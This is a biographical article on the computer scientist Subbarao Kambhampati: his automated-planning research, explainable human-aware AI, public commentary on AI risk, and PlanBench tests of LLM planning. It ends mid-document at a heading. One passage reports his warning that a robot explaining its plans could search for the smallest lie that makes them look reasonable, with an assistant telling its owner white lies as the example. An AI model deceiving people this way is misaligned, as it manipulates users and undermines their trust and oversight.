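# Subbarao Kambhampati: from automated planning research to public skepticism about large language models

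## Education, career at Arizona State University and research on automated planning

Subbarao Kambhampati is a computer scientist at Arizona State University (ASU) who mainly studies automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) concerned with computing a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. People outside that field know him mostly as a skeptic about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. He disputes the claim that these models reason and plan, and journalists often quote him about it. From 2016 to 2018 he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the main scientific societies in AI.

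Kambhampati received a B.Tech. in electrical engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology, Madras, in 1983. According to his curriculum vitae (Kambhampati, 2024), he then spent a few months as a research assistant at Carnegie Mellon before moving to the University of Maryland, where he earned a master's degree in 1985 and a doctorate in 1989. His first journal article, written with L. S. Davis in 1986, was about finding paths for mobile robots, but his doctorate was on a more abstract kind of planning. The University of Maryland's alumni profile, *Subbarao Kambhampati*, lists his adviser as James Hendler, who also became known for work on the Semantic Web.

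Kambhampati joined ASU in August 1991, after almost two years as a research associate at Stanford's Center for Design Research. He became an associate professor in 1996 and a full professor in 2000. He is still a professor there, now in the School of Computing and AI, and his 2024 curriculum vitae also lists him as chief AI officer of AI Foundation since 2018. At ASU he runs a research group named Yochan. The group's blog explains that *yochana* means a plot or a plan in Sanskrit (Yochan Research Group, 2007).

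### A planning problem with three blocks

Researchers in automated planning have long tested their ideas on Blocksworld, a toy problem in which a hand must restack blocks into a required order. Suppose three blocks, A, B and C, stand side by side on a table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, needs an explicit description of what the hand can do. Before the action "put x on y", both x and y must be clear, meaning that nothing is on top of them. Afterwards, x is on y and no longer where it was, and y is no longer clear.

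The solution here is to put B on C, then A on B. The opposite order fails because once A is on B, block B is no longer clear, so the hand cannot pick it up and place it on C. Each goal is easy to reach on its own, and the only difficulty is that one action can undo the conditions another needs.

A short program can check such a plan in one pass, without any information about how the plan was found. It starts with the list of facts about the table, confirms that B and C are clear, updates the list as the first action prescribes, confirms that A and B are clear, updates the list again, and looks for the two goal facts at the end. Finding a plan is harder. In *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, Kambhampati and Hendler (1992) described the general problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as problems grow. Their planner took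 4 seconds to solve a problem with four blocks and almost half an hour to solve one with twelve.

An LLM given the same problem in words extends the text piece by piece, following patterns it learned in training, and may or may not keep track of which blocks are clear. A planner returns a sequence of actions only after confirming, from the descriptions of those actions, that the sequence reaches the goal.

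Blocksworld, a toy problem about stacking blocks, has recurred throughout Kambhampati's career. When the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) honoured him in 2019, Arizona State University's *ACM Fellow honor adds to professor’s career achievements in computing* included a photograph of him next to a laboratory robot that had just stacked some alphabet blocks. He later used Blocksworld to test LLMs.

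### Repairing old plans

Planners of the 1980s did not store their solutions for reuse. After taking half an hour to plan a twelve-block tower, a planner would take another half hour on a tower that differed by one block. Kambhampati's dissertation, *Flexible reuse and modification in hierarchical planning*, addressed this inefficiency. The system he built for it, PRIAR, is also the subject of the 1992 article with Hendler.

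A program needs a record of why a plan worked in order to repair it. Kambhampati and Hendler therefore had the planner store each plan with an explanation of its correctness, which they called the validation structure. It consists of links with four parts: an effect, the step that produces it, a condition that the effect satisfies, and the step that needs this condition. In the three-block plan, one link runs from the step "put B on C" to the goal "B is on C". Another runs from the starting state, where A is clear, to the step that picks A up. A plan is correct if every goal and every condition of every step has a link supporting it, and if no step in between undoes the effect a link depends on. Kambhampati and Hendler also required each link to contribute, directly or through other steps, to some goal, so that the plan contains nothing unnecessary.

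A program can use this structure to work out how a change in the problem affects the plan. If A no longer has to be on B, the link to that goal is unnecessary, and PRIAR can remove the step that achieved the goal. If the new problem requires A to be on another block, D, no link supports that goal and the plan has a gap. If D is on A at the start, the link that relied on A being clear no longer holds.

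PRIAR first matches the objects of the old problem to those of the new one and marks where the starting states and goals differ. It then checks the links, removes steps that are no longer useful, and inserts a placeholder task wherever a link is missing or broken. The ordinary planner solves these placeholders as small planning problems, favoring the choices estimated to disturb the steps kept from the old plan least. If the old plan does not help, the planner can backtrack over the repairs until it is planning from scratch, so it can still solve any problem it could solve before.

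A planner with a library of old plans must choose which one to reuse. In *Mapping and Retrieval During Plan Reuse* (1990), Kambhampati proposed ranking the plans by how much the new problem would damage their links, because that damage predicts the effort of repair better than surface resemblance between the problems does.

To measure the benefit, Kambhampati and Hendler ran about 80 sets of Blocksworld trials. The times below are for problems that require putting arbitrarily arranged blocks into one stack, first without a stored plan and then starting from the plan for three blocks.

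| Blocks in the new problem | Planning from scratch (seconds) | Repairing the three-block plan (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 79.3 | 17.4 |
| 10 | 401.5 | 71.4 |
| 12 | 1,758.6 | 77.1 |

PRIAR solved the twelve-block problem faster when it started from a more similar plan, taking 21.2 seconds with a ten-block plan. Across all the trials, reuse saved between 30 and 98 percent of the planning time, averaging 79 percent. These savings are relative to one planner of the period, and reuse saves less time when the planner is faster. Kambhampati and Hendler reported similar improvements in a second domain, the machining of simple mechanical parts, where the planner had to work alongside other programs that had already built on its earlier plan.

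Other researchers at the time also reused plans, but with looser standards. Kristian Hammond's program CHEF adapted stored plans by rules of thumb, then ran them through a simulator to see whether they worked. Kambhampati and Hendler objected that such rules ignore why a plan's steps work together, and so can produce plans that are wrong even according to the program's own knowledge. PRIAR preserved the explanation of a plan's correctness while repairing it. Kambhampati and Hendler acknowledged that this explanation is only as accurate as the planner's description of the world. If a greasy block keeps slipping out of the robot's fingers, repeatedly repairing the plan will not help.

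### One account of many planners

By the early 1990s the field had many planning algorithms and no easy way to compare them. In *Planning as refinement search*, Kambhampati, Knoblock and Yang (1995) argued that this was partly because the inventors of different planners had described them in different terms. To make comparison easier, they described all of the planners as versions of a single procedure.

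Refinement planning begins with every possible sequence of actions and discards sequences until a solution is left. A program can't list them all, so it uses a partial plan, a short list of constraints that represents every sequence satisfying them. An empty partial plan excludes nothing. In the three-block problem, adding the constraint "some step puts B on C" removes every sequence without such a step, and adding "some step puts A on B" removes more. To decide which step comes first, the planner can split the remaining sequences into one branch for each order. It drops the branch that puts A on B first, because B can't be moved while A is on top of it. The other branch contains the two-step solution. A course blog post, *Refinement Planning Mandatory reading for next class* (2008), summarizes the method as "split and prune".

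In this view, well-known planners differ in which constraints they add. A planner that works forward from the starting state fixes the first action, then the second, and can always compute exactly what the table looks like. One that works backward from the goal fixes the last action first. A partial-order planner adds steps without fixing when they happen and orders them only if they interfere with each other. This avoids early commitments, but it takes more work to determine what is true at any given point. Kambhampati, Knoblock and Yang analysed how such choices affect the number of partial plans a planner has to search and the effort each one requires.

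Two years later, Kambhampati (1997) presented the idea to a wider audience in *Refinement Planning as a Unifying Framework for Plan Synthesis*, a "brand-name-free" introduction to the field in the AAAI's magazine. He argued that refinement planning covers most of the algorithms that researchers had developed or were developing. This was a strong claim, because within about three years several new planners had appeared that seemed to work on quite different principles. One of them, Graphplan, by Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst, was much faster than its predecessors on many problems.

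Kambhampati treated the newer programs as refinement planners that delay splitting the search into branches. When two orders of actions are possible, an older planner creates a branch for each and explores them one after the other. Graphplan keeps both possibilities in one compact structure, prunes what it can there, and searches for a plan only at the end. In *Challenges in Bridging Plan Synthesis Paradigms* (1997), Kambhampati named such programs disjunctive planners and presented ways of combining their strengths with those of the older methods as challenges to his colleagues.

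A unifying account of this kind separates ideas that had been combined in particular programs, so that researchers can reuse them individually, though it doesn't by itself solve any planning problem faster. Kambhampati and his doctoral student Biplav Srivastava used it to generate domain-specific planners from specifications, in work published in 1998. His group's next large body of work used an idea from Graphplan.

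### Estimates from planning graphs

A forward-searching planner has a choice of actions at every step, and most of them do not help it reach the goal. It can search much less by using a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, to explore the most promising states first. For decades people wrote these heuristics by hand for each kind of problem, but a general planner has to derive them from the descriptions of the actions alone.

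Graphplan uses a compact, layered structure called the planning graph. The first layer holds the facts true at the start, the second holds every action those facts permit, and the third holds every fact that could be true after one round of actions. The layers continue to alternate between actions and facts. Once a fact appears, it stays in every later layer, even though a real action may make it false. This simplification makes the graph quick to build, but the graph also overstates what can be achieved, so Graphplan marks pairs of actions or facts that cannot occur together in the same layer.

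In the three-block problem, "A is on B" and "B is on C" both appear after one round because each goal alone takes one action. But the hand can move B only if its top is clear, and putting A on B covers it, so the graph marks the two actions, and the facts they produce, as incompatible in that round. The mark is gone after the second round because the hand can place B on C first and then A on B. The second layer is therefore the earliest in which all the goals appear without a conflict, which matches the two steps of the shortest plan. In harder problems, the layer number may be lower than the number of steps in the shortest plan, but it is never higher, and a planner can compute it without searching for the plan.

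Kambhampati's group turned this observation into a family of heuristics. XuanLong Nguyen, Kambhampati and Romeo Sanchez Nigenda published the main account in 2002, showing how to use planning graphs to guide both state-by-state search and methods that treat planning as a constraint problem. Adding up separate estimates for each goal is often more informative than counting layers, though the total can be too high when one action serves several goals. The marked conflicts help to correct sums that ignore how goals interfere.

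Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner had already shown that a planner could get useful estimates by ignoring the facts that actions make false, and Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel built the very successful planner FF on a closely related idea. The ASU group added a systematic study of how much information the planning graph holds and how far its uses can be extended. With Minh Do, Kambhampati built Sapa, a planner for actions that take time and use up resources, and with Daniel Bryce and David Smith he extended the heuristics to cases where the planner does not know exactly which state it is in. A 2003 invited talk was titled "1001 ways to skin a planning graph for heuristic fun and profit". The number of blocks or trucks that a general planner could handle rose steeply in these years, and by 2006 Kambhampati was lecturing on a "scalability revolution" in planning.

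### Planning with an incomplete model

All of this assumed that someone had correctly written down what each action requires and changes. Kambhampati's 1997 overview had listed other difficulties, such as a world that changes by itself or that the agent can only partly observe. But even when the world is fully observable and changes only through the agent's actions, writing the descriptions takes expert labour, and the greasy block example from 1992 shows what happens when they leave something out. As planners became faster, the work of writing descriptions increasingly looked like the main obstacle to using planners.

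Kambhampati used the term "model-lite" planning for attempts to plan without a complete model of the domain. The Office of Naval Research funded a project on its foundations from 2008 to 2011. He published one line of this work with his students Tuan Nguyen and Sarath Sreedharan in 2017 as *Robust planning with incomplete domain models*. In this approach, the people who write the model list the action requirements and effects they are certain of, and may also list possible ones, with a probability for each if they have it. Each way of deciding which of the possible requirements and effects are real gives a complete model that might be the true one. A plan's robustness is the total probability of the models in which it reaches the goal.

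As an example of the calculation, consider a version of Blocksworld in which all the blocks are wet. The modeler is unsure whether the hand can grip a wet block and whether wiping a block dries it. These two doubts give four possible models, assumed here to be equally likely. The old two-step plan works in the two models where the hand can grip wet blocks, so its robustness is 0.5. A longer plan that wipes each block before lifting it also works in the model where the hand can't grip wet blocks but wiping dries them, so its robustness is 0.75. An ordinary planner, which looks for the shortest plan under one fixed model, would not favor the longer plan.

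Robust planning requires more computation than classical planning. Ten doubts about a model give 1,024 possible models, and each further doubt doubles the number, so a planner for large problems has to approximate. Robust planning also gives a weaker guarantee. A classical plan is correct if the model is correct, but a robust plan has only a probability of success, which depends on the modeller having listed the right doubts.

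In 2017, Kambhampati and Hankz Hankui Zhuo compared two methods of planning with an incomplete model, both of which draw on a library of plans known to have worked. One drafts a plan from the incomplete model and patches it with fragments of the stored plans. The other uses the stored plans to improve the model before planning. PRIAR, the system from Kambhampati's dissertation, reused old plans to save time and relied on the model for knowledge. In the 2017 methods, old plans also supply knowledge missing from the model.

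### Recognition and students

In 1994, the National Science Foundation gave Kambhampati a Young Investigator award, worth $500,000 with matching funds, for a project on making planning techniques more general and efficient. He was elected a fellow of the AAAI in 2004, the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2017 (ASU News, *Exemplary leadership, significant contributions earn ASU professors AAAS Fellow status*, 2017) and the ACM in 2019. The ACM's citation opens with his "contributions to automated planning". In 2010, the main planning conference recognised his constraint-based work with an honourable mention in its award for influential papers, for an article he had written with Minh Do ten years earlier.

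Kambhampati received his most recent major award, the AAAI/EAAI Patrick Henry Winston Outstanding Educator Award, in February 2025. The citation, quoted in AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAAI2025 award winners* (2025), lists his "broad and sustained engagement with the public on AI and its societal impact" first, followed by his teaching materials and mentoring. Hendler, his former adviser, won the AAAI's Feigenbaum Prize at the same conference, partly for research on planning.

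By November 2024, Kambhampati had supervised 31 doctoral dissertations. Laurie Ihrig wrote one of the first, in 1996, on replaying the decisions behind earlier plans. Most dissertations from the following decade deal with planning methods or with combining information from databases. From about 2014, the topics shift to robots that work in teams with people, and then to explanation, trust and human-aware AI. Human-aware AI is the design of systems that take into account what the people around them know, expect and want.

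## AAAI presidency, human-aware AI and early public commentary, 2016 to 2022

Kambhampati became president of the AAAI in 2016, as AI was spreading from research labs to phones. The association elects fellows, gives awards and runs one of the field's main conferences. ASU News' *ASU professor* (2017), an interview with Kambhampati, describes it as the largest organization of scientists and engineers in AI. Yolanda Gil succeeded him in 2018, at the end of his two-year term. He also sat on the founding board of the Partnership on AI, which aims to establish good practices and ethical guidelines for the industry. The partnership's members included Amazon, Facebook, Google DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft.

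As president, Kambhampati spoke to the public far more than before, in debates, on a museum panel and in an episode of a Netflix science series. According to his home page, he "did his bit to save the world from the impending Robot armageddon" during his presidency.

### Human-aware AI

By then his research was mainly about machines that work with people. He was program chair of the 2016 International Joint Conference on AI, whose special theme was human-aware AI, and he chose the same subject for his presidential address in New Orleans in February 2018. The written version, *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019), describes such systems as goal-directed and autonomous, but also able to collaborate with people.

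He argued that AI's best-known successes had come either far from people, as with the Mars rovers, or in contests against them, as with the chess computer Deep Blue. Researchers had avoided mixed human-AI teams partly because these seemed like cheating, since the person might be doing the intelligent part. Kambhampati replied that working with others takes intelligence too, and that human brains may have evolved largely for that purpose. *AI-HRI Brings New Dimensions to Human-Aware Design for Human-Aware AI* (2022) points out that neither the address nor the article formally defines human-aware AI. It leaves open, for example, whether a program that has only learned patterns from data about people would qualify.

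A classical planner works from a single model of its task. In the technical proposal, a human-aware planner must also estimate the person's goals and abilities, so that it can help or keep out of the way. It must estimate what the person believes about the robot too, so that it can tell when the robot's behavior will seem strange.

### Explaining a plan by correcting a model

PRIAR, the planner from Kambhampati's dissertation, could justify its plans, but only in terms of its own model. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, called this kind of explanation a soliloquy. It may help an expert debug the planner, but it does little for someone with a different picture of the situation. Kambhampati and his coauthors proposed model reconciliation, in which a robot explains a plan by correcting the person's model until the plan makes sense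 in it.

Suppose a robot is searching a damaged building while a commander follows its progress on an old map. The map shows two routes to the goal, a north corridor that takes 3 minutes and a middle corridor that takes 5. The robot has discovered that rubble now blocks the north corridor, a collapsed wall has opened a gap into the lower hall, and the lower hall is flooded. Without the flooding, the route through the gap would take 2 minutes. The robot takes the middle corridor, and the commander wonders why it is not using the north one.

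| Corrections the robot gives | Route the commander then expects |
|---|---|
| None | North corridor, 3 minutes |
| Water in the lower hall | North corridor, 3 minutes |
| Gap in the wall | Lower hall, 2 minutes |
| Rubble in the north corridor | Middle corridor, 5 minutes |
| Rubble and water | Middle corridor, 5 minutes |
| All three | Middle corridor, 5 minutes |

Reporting the rubble is enough to explain the robot's plan. In the notation of the 2017 paper, C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. An explanation is complete if C(π, M) = C*(M) in the person's corrected model. In the person's model, the robot's plan costs 5 minutes and the cheapest plan costs 3 before the correction, and both cost 5 after it. The smallest set of corrections that achieves this equality is called a minimally complete explanation.

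Such an explanation may stop working if the commander learns more. If the commander later hears about the gap but not the water, the lower hall looks like the best route and the robot's choice is puzzling again. Mentioning both the rubble and the water prevents this, because no further fact about the building can then make another route look better. Chakraborti and colleagues called explanations with this property monotonic. They are often longer than minimally complete explanations but can be shorter than a full list of differences.

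To find the smallest explanation, the program searches through models much as a planner searches through states. It starts with the person's model, makes one correction at a time, and checks whether the robot's plan is now optimal. Each check can require solving a planning problem, so the program first tries corrections involving actions in the robot's plan or the plan the person expects.

The robot could also do what the commander expects, which requires no explanation. If clearing the rubble takes 10 minutes, using the north corridor takes 13 minutes in all. Kambhampati's group used the term "explicable" for a plan that matches the person's expectations. A robot can also compromise by choosing a plan that is somewhat worse than the best one but needs a shorter explanation.

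In a follow-up paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested these ideas on students in a simulated search and rescue task. In the first study, 22 participants explained routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking corrections on it. Those with no limit on length mostly listed every difference between the maps, while those who had to use as little information as possible mostly produced minimally complete explanations. Participants agreed more strongly that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments, some comparing the costs of different routes.

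In the second study, 27 participants judged whether a robot's route was the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. After an explanation, they judged the route correctly in the great majority of cases. They asked for explanations less often when the plan was explicable, but still did so about a third of the time, perhaps because they wanted to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer and finding the best route by eye is hard. Explicable plans had an average cost of 16 for the robot, compared with 8.5 for the compromises, which needed one correction, and 5.5 for the best plans, which needed 2.5.

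These results support the method only for small problems where the robot and the person disagree about a map. The algorithm also assumed that the robot had the person's full model and that the person could plan as well as the robot. Outside the laboratory, a robot has to guess what someone believes. The group later extended the work to uncertain models and to several listeners with different beliefs. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) describe the approach at book length in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*.

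The original method also treats the robot's model as correct, although the person may know something the robot has missed. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes correcting both the person's model and the robot's, using an LLM for the conversation and a formal planning model to represent the robot's knowledge. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) applies the idea to robots that share control with the person they assist.

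In his address, Kambhampati warned that a robot that can correct someone's beliefs can also move that person toward a false model, and that the same search will find the smallest lie that makes its plan look reasonable. His example was a personal assistant that tells white lies to make its owner eat healthily. He did not settle when, if ever, such lies would be acceptable.

### Superintelligence and the poll of AAAI fellows

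In 2017 the writer Byron Reese interviewed Kambhampati for the podcast Voices in AI. When Reese asked about Elon Musk's warnings, Kambhampati said he respected the few people who thought about superintelligence, machines far more intelligent than humans. But he called the public fascination with it "a huge distraction" from the effects AI was already having, and he saw no technical basis for the fear.

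Kambhampati did not rule out machine intelligence. He told Reese that he knew of no theoretical reason why a computer could not write a symphony that people enjoy. As a student, he recalled, he had mostly read outsiders' arguments that AI was impossible, and now he was reading that it would take over the world. He placed himself between the two positions.

For the timing, he cited a poll of AAAI fellows, whose median estimate for human-level AI he remembered as something like 50 to 75 years. The AAAI did send its fellows a poll in March 2016, on behalf of Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of 193 fellows answered its single question, about when "we will achieve Superintelligence". None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. The median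 answer was therefore "more than 25 years", which is too broad to establish a figure of 50 to 75 years. Kambhampati may have had another poll in mind, since he spoke of human-level intelligence and this one asked about something more advanced. Forecasts have since moved closer. In a large survey of AI researchers in 2023, the combined estimate was a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

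Etzioni had used his poll to argue that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell disagreed in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), pointing out that the poll had asked only about timing. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. He and Dafoe compared ignoring a risk because it is decades away to ignoring climate change. They also noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

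Dafoe and Russell's argument predates Kambhampati's interview but applies to part of what he said. A distant danger can still be real, and preparing for it may take decades. They also gave the kind of technical reason that he found missing. People might deploy a system that pursues a goal more intelligently than those who specified the goal, and might be unable to predict its behavior or undo the results. His complaint about public attention is separate, because news coverage can neglect present harms even if the distant risk is real.

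### Regulation, weapons and jobs

Kambhampati thought present harms were a better target for regulation. He supported the European Union's data protection law, which many people read as giving individuals a right to an explanation when a machine makes a decision about them, such as refusing a loan. He argued that data about society as it is can be a poor guide to how it should be. For example, he said an image search for "professor" returned mostly white men, and a program that learned from those pictures would treat the pattern as a rule. He acknowledged that it was still unclear what counts as a good explanation, since people often make up reasons after the fact. He gave the example of financial experts, who explain every evening why the market moved but could not have predicted it that morning.

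Kambhampati gave his views on autonomous weapons as an individual, not on behalf of the AAAI. Although he described himself as a pacifist, he doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between autonomous and other weapons, because many existing systems already act with considerable autonomy. Some decisions happen so fast that a human supervisor has little real control. He worried more about "stupid autonomy" than about making autonomous systems more intelligent. However, the lack of a clear line does not show that regulation is impossible, and if supervisors have little real control over fast decisions, that could equally be a reason to limit such systems.

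Kambhampati expected AI to eliminate some jobs and was not confident that enough new ones would replace them. He thought routine work, whether manual or intellectual, was most at risk, and gave truck drivers and paralegals as examples. He expected care of the sick and elderly to be harder to automate because it requires several different abilities in a single day. He wanted governments to prepare retraining programs.

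In his most specific forecast, he told ASU News that there would be "many fewer" radiologists because machines already read X-rays better, and he joked to Reese that mothers should not let their children go into the profession. He gave no date or number. The forecast also fits poorly with his reasoning about care work, since radiologists do more than read images. In the podcast he said only that machines were better at several narrow tasks, which is a much weaker claim than saying they could do the job.

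### Columns for The Hill and the AI Foundation

After his presidency, Kambhampati wrote columns about the social effects of AI for The Hill, a Washington political newspaper. His late 2019 column *Perception won't be reality, once AI can manipulate what we see* discussed deepfakes, synthetic recordings that imitate real people. At the time, programs could still detect many fakes from small errors in the pixels or the background. Kambhampati expected those errors to disappear and recommended checking where a recording comes from, for example with cryptographic signatures. He thought deepfakes would be most dangerous in the years before people stopped trusting their eyes and ears.

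In February 2021, Kambhampati presented human-aware AI to general readers in *Will Artificial Intel get along with us?*, published in The Hill. He compared a machine's explanations to a doctor's, which differ for a patient and a colleague. He also returned to the risk of manipulation. People tend to treat simple programs as if they had human feelings, he wrote, but they can also make the opposite mistake and fail to notice that an apparently simple tool is building a model of them. His example was social media platforms that profile their users to target messages.

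Kambhampati had a professional interest in both subjects. He was chief AI officer of the AI Foundation, which developed realistic AI companions and had released a platform to combat deepfakes in the 2020 American elections. The columns' biographical notes disclosed his position, and the company promoted the 2021 column on its website in *Will AI get Along With Us?* (2021).

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

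The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognize a face without being able to state the rules they use. Such knowledge is tacit, while knowledge they can state, such as the rules of chess or a company's procedures, is explicit. In the 2017 podcast Kambhampati had already used this distinction to explain why computers mastered chess before they could reliably recognize a chess piece. Programmers could write down how to search for a move, but not how to recognize a piece by sight.

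Learning from examples solved much of the problem of tacit knowledge. In "Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge", a 2021 viewpoint in Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati argued that researchers had drawn the wrong lesson from this success and were using the same method where people already had explicit knowledge to offer. He had heard of companies converting their operating procedures into training data so that a program could learn the procedures from it. He also criticized researchers who had trained a program to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle has simple rules. He compared this approach to a new employee who refuses to read the company's instructions and insists on learning everything by watching colleagues.

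The Rubik's Cube example is weaker than it looks. The rules determine which turns are possible, but not which one to make next. A program can calculate guidance for that choice from the rules, as the planning-graph heuristics of Kambhampati's group do, or learn it from examples. Which method works better depends on the problem.

His safety argument, which does not depend on the puzzle, is that a system that develops its own internal concepts may share no vocabulary with the people who have to check its decisions, and they may have no direct way to give it a rule. He gave the example of surgical pen marks next to harmless moles, which could mislead a commercial program for detecting melanoma. A doctor could explain in one sentence that the marks are irrelevant, but a program that learns only from images has no obvious way to use that explanation.

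Kambhampati answered "Perhaps" to the objection that learning systems might eventually develop language and explicit rules, as humans did with brains that are also learning networks. But he thought they were still far from doing so, and that refusing to use available knowledge was causing problems now. He also conceded that no one had found a fully principled way to combine learning with explicit knowledge, and that rules had failed for tasks such as face recognition.

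### Fluent imitation

He applied this distinction to language models in an essay that first appeared on the Communications of the ACM blog. The later version, *Broad and Shallow AI* (Kambhampati, 2022), compared GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to his son as a toddler, who used to "talk" on the phone with perfect pauses and gestures but hardly any words. GPT-3 could write about almost anything but had no separate model of the subject to check its text against. Deep Blue, by contrast, was deep and narrow, because it played chess superbly but could do nothing else.

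Kambhampati based this on how such models learn. During training, a model receives part of a sentence, such as "The quick brown fox", and predicts the next word. If it predicts "ran" and the text has "jumped", the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. GPT-3 has 175 billion of these numbers. The process rewards plausible continuations but does not guarantee that they are true. He stressed that this applies to a model's correct and polite statements as much as to its false or offensive ones.

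Training on accurate text can produce many accurate answers, even without a guarantee of accuracy, and Kambhampati acknowledged that language models were matching people on many simple tests. He also rejected the easy dismissal that they "don't get the meaning", because people, too, get part of a word's meaning from its relations to other words. He suspected that the argument over understanding might never end, because critics might remain unconvinced even if models passed every test.

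Kambhampati thought language models could help people write, especially in a language they did not know well. One of his doctoral students from China used to improve his English by typing sentences into Google and studying the results, and Kambhampati thought a language model would have served him much better. He also granted that the models were good at translating between formats, including turning a description of a program into code, and expected this to let people give computers instructions in ordinary language. In these uses, a person can check the result before relying on it. He worried more about products that gave a model's answers directly to the public, and cited a medical chatbot based on GPT-3 that had reportedly advised a test patient to commit suicide.

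### AI as a natural science

By June 2022 he had turned to how these models were changing AI research. In "AI as (an Ersatz) Natural Science?", an essay in Communications of the ACM (2022), he argued that part of AI was ceasing to be engineering. An engineer designs a bridge for a purpose and can say in advance what load it will carry, whereas researchers train a large model and then have to find out what it can do. Kambhampati joked that no civil engineer would be delighted to learn that a bridge also levitates on alternate Saturdays. AI researchers had recently discovered that GPT-3 answered reasoning questions better if the prompt included "Let's think step by step", and some suspected that the image generator DALL-E had a secret language.

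He compared the new work to biology, where researchers observe an organism, intervene and look for regularities, usually without proofs. Large models are easier to experiment on than living things, but he called the result an ersatz science because its objects are artificial. His group's next project, the planning test PlanBench, is the same kind of research.

Kambhampati, who came from automated planning, saw little prospect of guarantees like a planner's for the accuracy or fairness of large learned models. People cannot prove that their decisions are right either, but courts can fine or imprison them, and he asked what the equivalent would be for a machine. He also asked which poorly understood systems people should be willing to create and deploy. Dafoe and Russell had raised a similar question about superintelligence in 2016, but Kambhampati was asking about models already in use.

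## Testing whether language models can plan, 2022 to 2024

In June 2022, Kambhampati's group published its first test of whether LLMs can plan. Other researchers had reported that GPT-3 and similar models could reason, based mostly on their success with short arithmetic and common-sense problems. *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) objected that such problems took too few steps to support the claim. Kambhampati and his three coauthors instead used problems like those in the International Planning Competition, where planning researchers compare their programs. They developed the test into PlanBench, a public benchmark that other groups can run on new models.

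GPT-4 came out in 2023. Its scores and those of GPT-3 describe early LLMs, not the models of 2026.

### From a formal problem to a prompt

An LLM needs the problem in words, so the group's software generated random Blocksworld problems and translated their formal descriptions using templates with a fixed phrase for each kind of fact and action. Each prompt began with the rules. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it, and it can hold only one block at a time. The prompt then gave a solved example and a new problem, for which the model had to write a plan.

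In one published example, a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to get the orange block onto the red one. GPT-3 generated a plan to unstack the yellow block, put it down, pick up the orange block and stack it on the red one. The software translated these phrases back into formal actions, and a verifier confirmed that each action was possible at that point in the plan and that the final arrangement met the goal. Any valid plan passed, even if a planner would have produced a different one.

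In another example, all the blocks start on the table. GPT-3 began by stacking the red block on the blue one, then tried to pick up the blue block while the red one was still on top of it. A verifier rejects this plan at the third action.

The 2022 paper covered several tasks besides ordinary planning, such as finding an optimal plan and replanning after an unexpected change. GPT-3 produced a valid plan for 3 of 500 ordinary problems and for none of the 500 that required replanning. It also failed all 500 problems that it could have solved by reusing the beginning of the example plan, a much simpler form of the reuse that Kambhampati had studied in his dissertation. Its best result was 387 of 500, on a task that listed the example's goals in a different order and required only repeating the example plan. Valmeekam and his coauthors did not claim that no LLM could ever do better.

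### Replacing the names

A model may solve a problem containing words such as "block" and "pick up" by drawing on what it has learned about blocks, so a correct plan does not show that it worked from the stated rules. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) therefore repeated the test with unrelated names. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", "on the table" became "planet" and "hand empty" became "harmony". They called this version Mystery Blocksworld. In a second version, they replaced the names with random strings of letters and digits.

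Renaming makes no difference to a planner because it never uses the meaning of a name. It checks whether an action is possible by looking for the symbols in the action's conditions in the current list of facts. If "harmony" replaces "hand empty" everywhere, each check has the same result, and the planner finds the same plan under new names. Drew McDermott had introduced disguised problems of this kind into the planning competition in 1998 to check that the planners did not depend on a particular domain.

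The main test set had 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The table shows how many of them the models solved when the prompts were in ordinary sentences.

| Model and prompt | Original names | Unrelated words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, one solved example | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4, one solved example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-4, no example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4, one example with each step explained | 214 | 54 | not reported |

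GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems with their original names and almost none when the names were replaced with unrelated words. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching, since reasoning "should be robust to name change". Explaining each step of the example doubled the score on the renamed problems, but only to 9 percent.

For comparison, the group gave 50 people one problem each with the original names, and 39 of them found a valid plan. The group also checked whether GPT-4's wrong plans were nearly right, using a simplification from the group's own planning-graph heuristics, in which actions never make a fact false. Even when the group also ignored the conditions each action requires, about 39 percent of the plans did not reach the goal. Many of GPT-4's failures therefore involved more than putting the right actions in the wrong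 order.

### Asking a model to check its own answers

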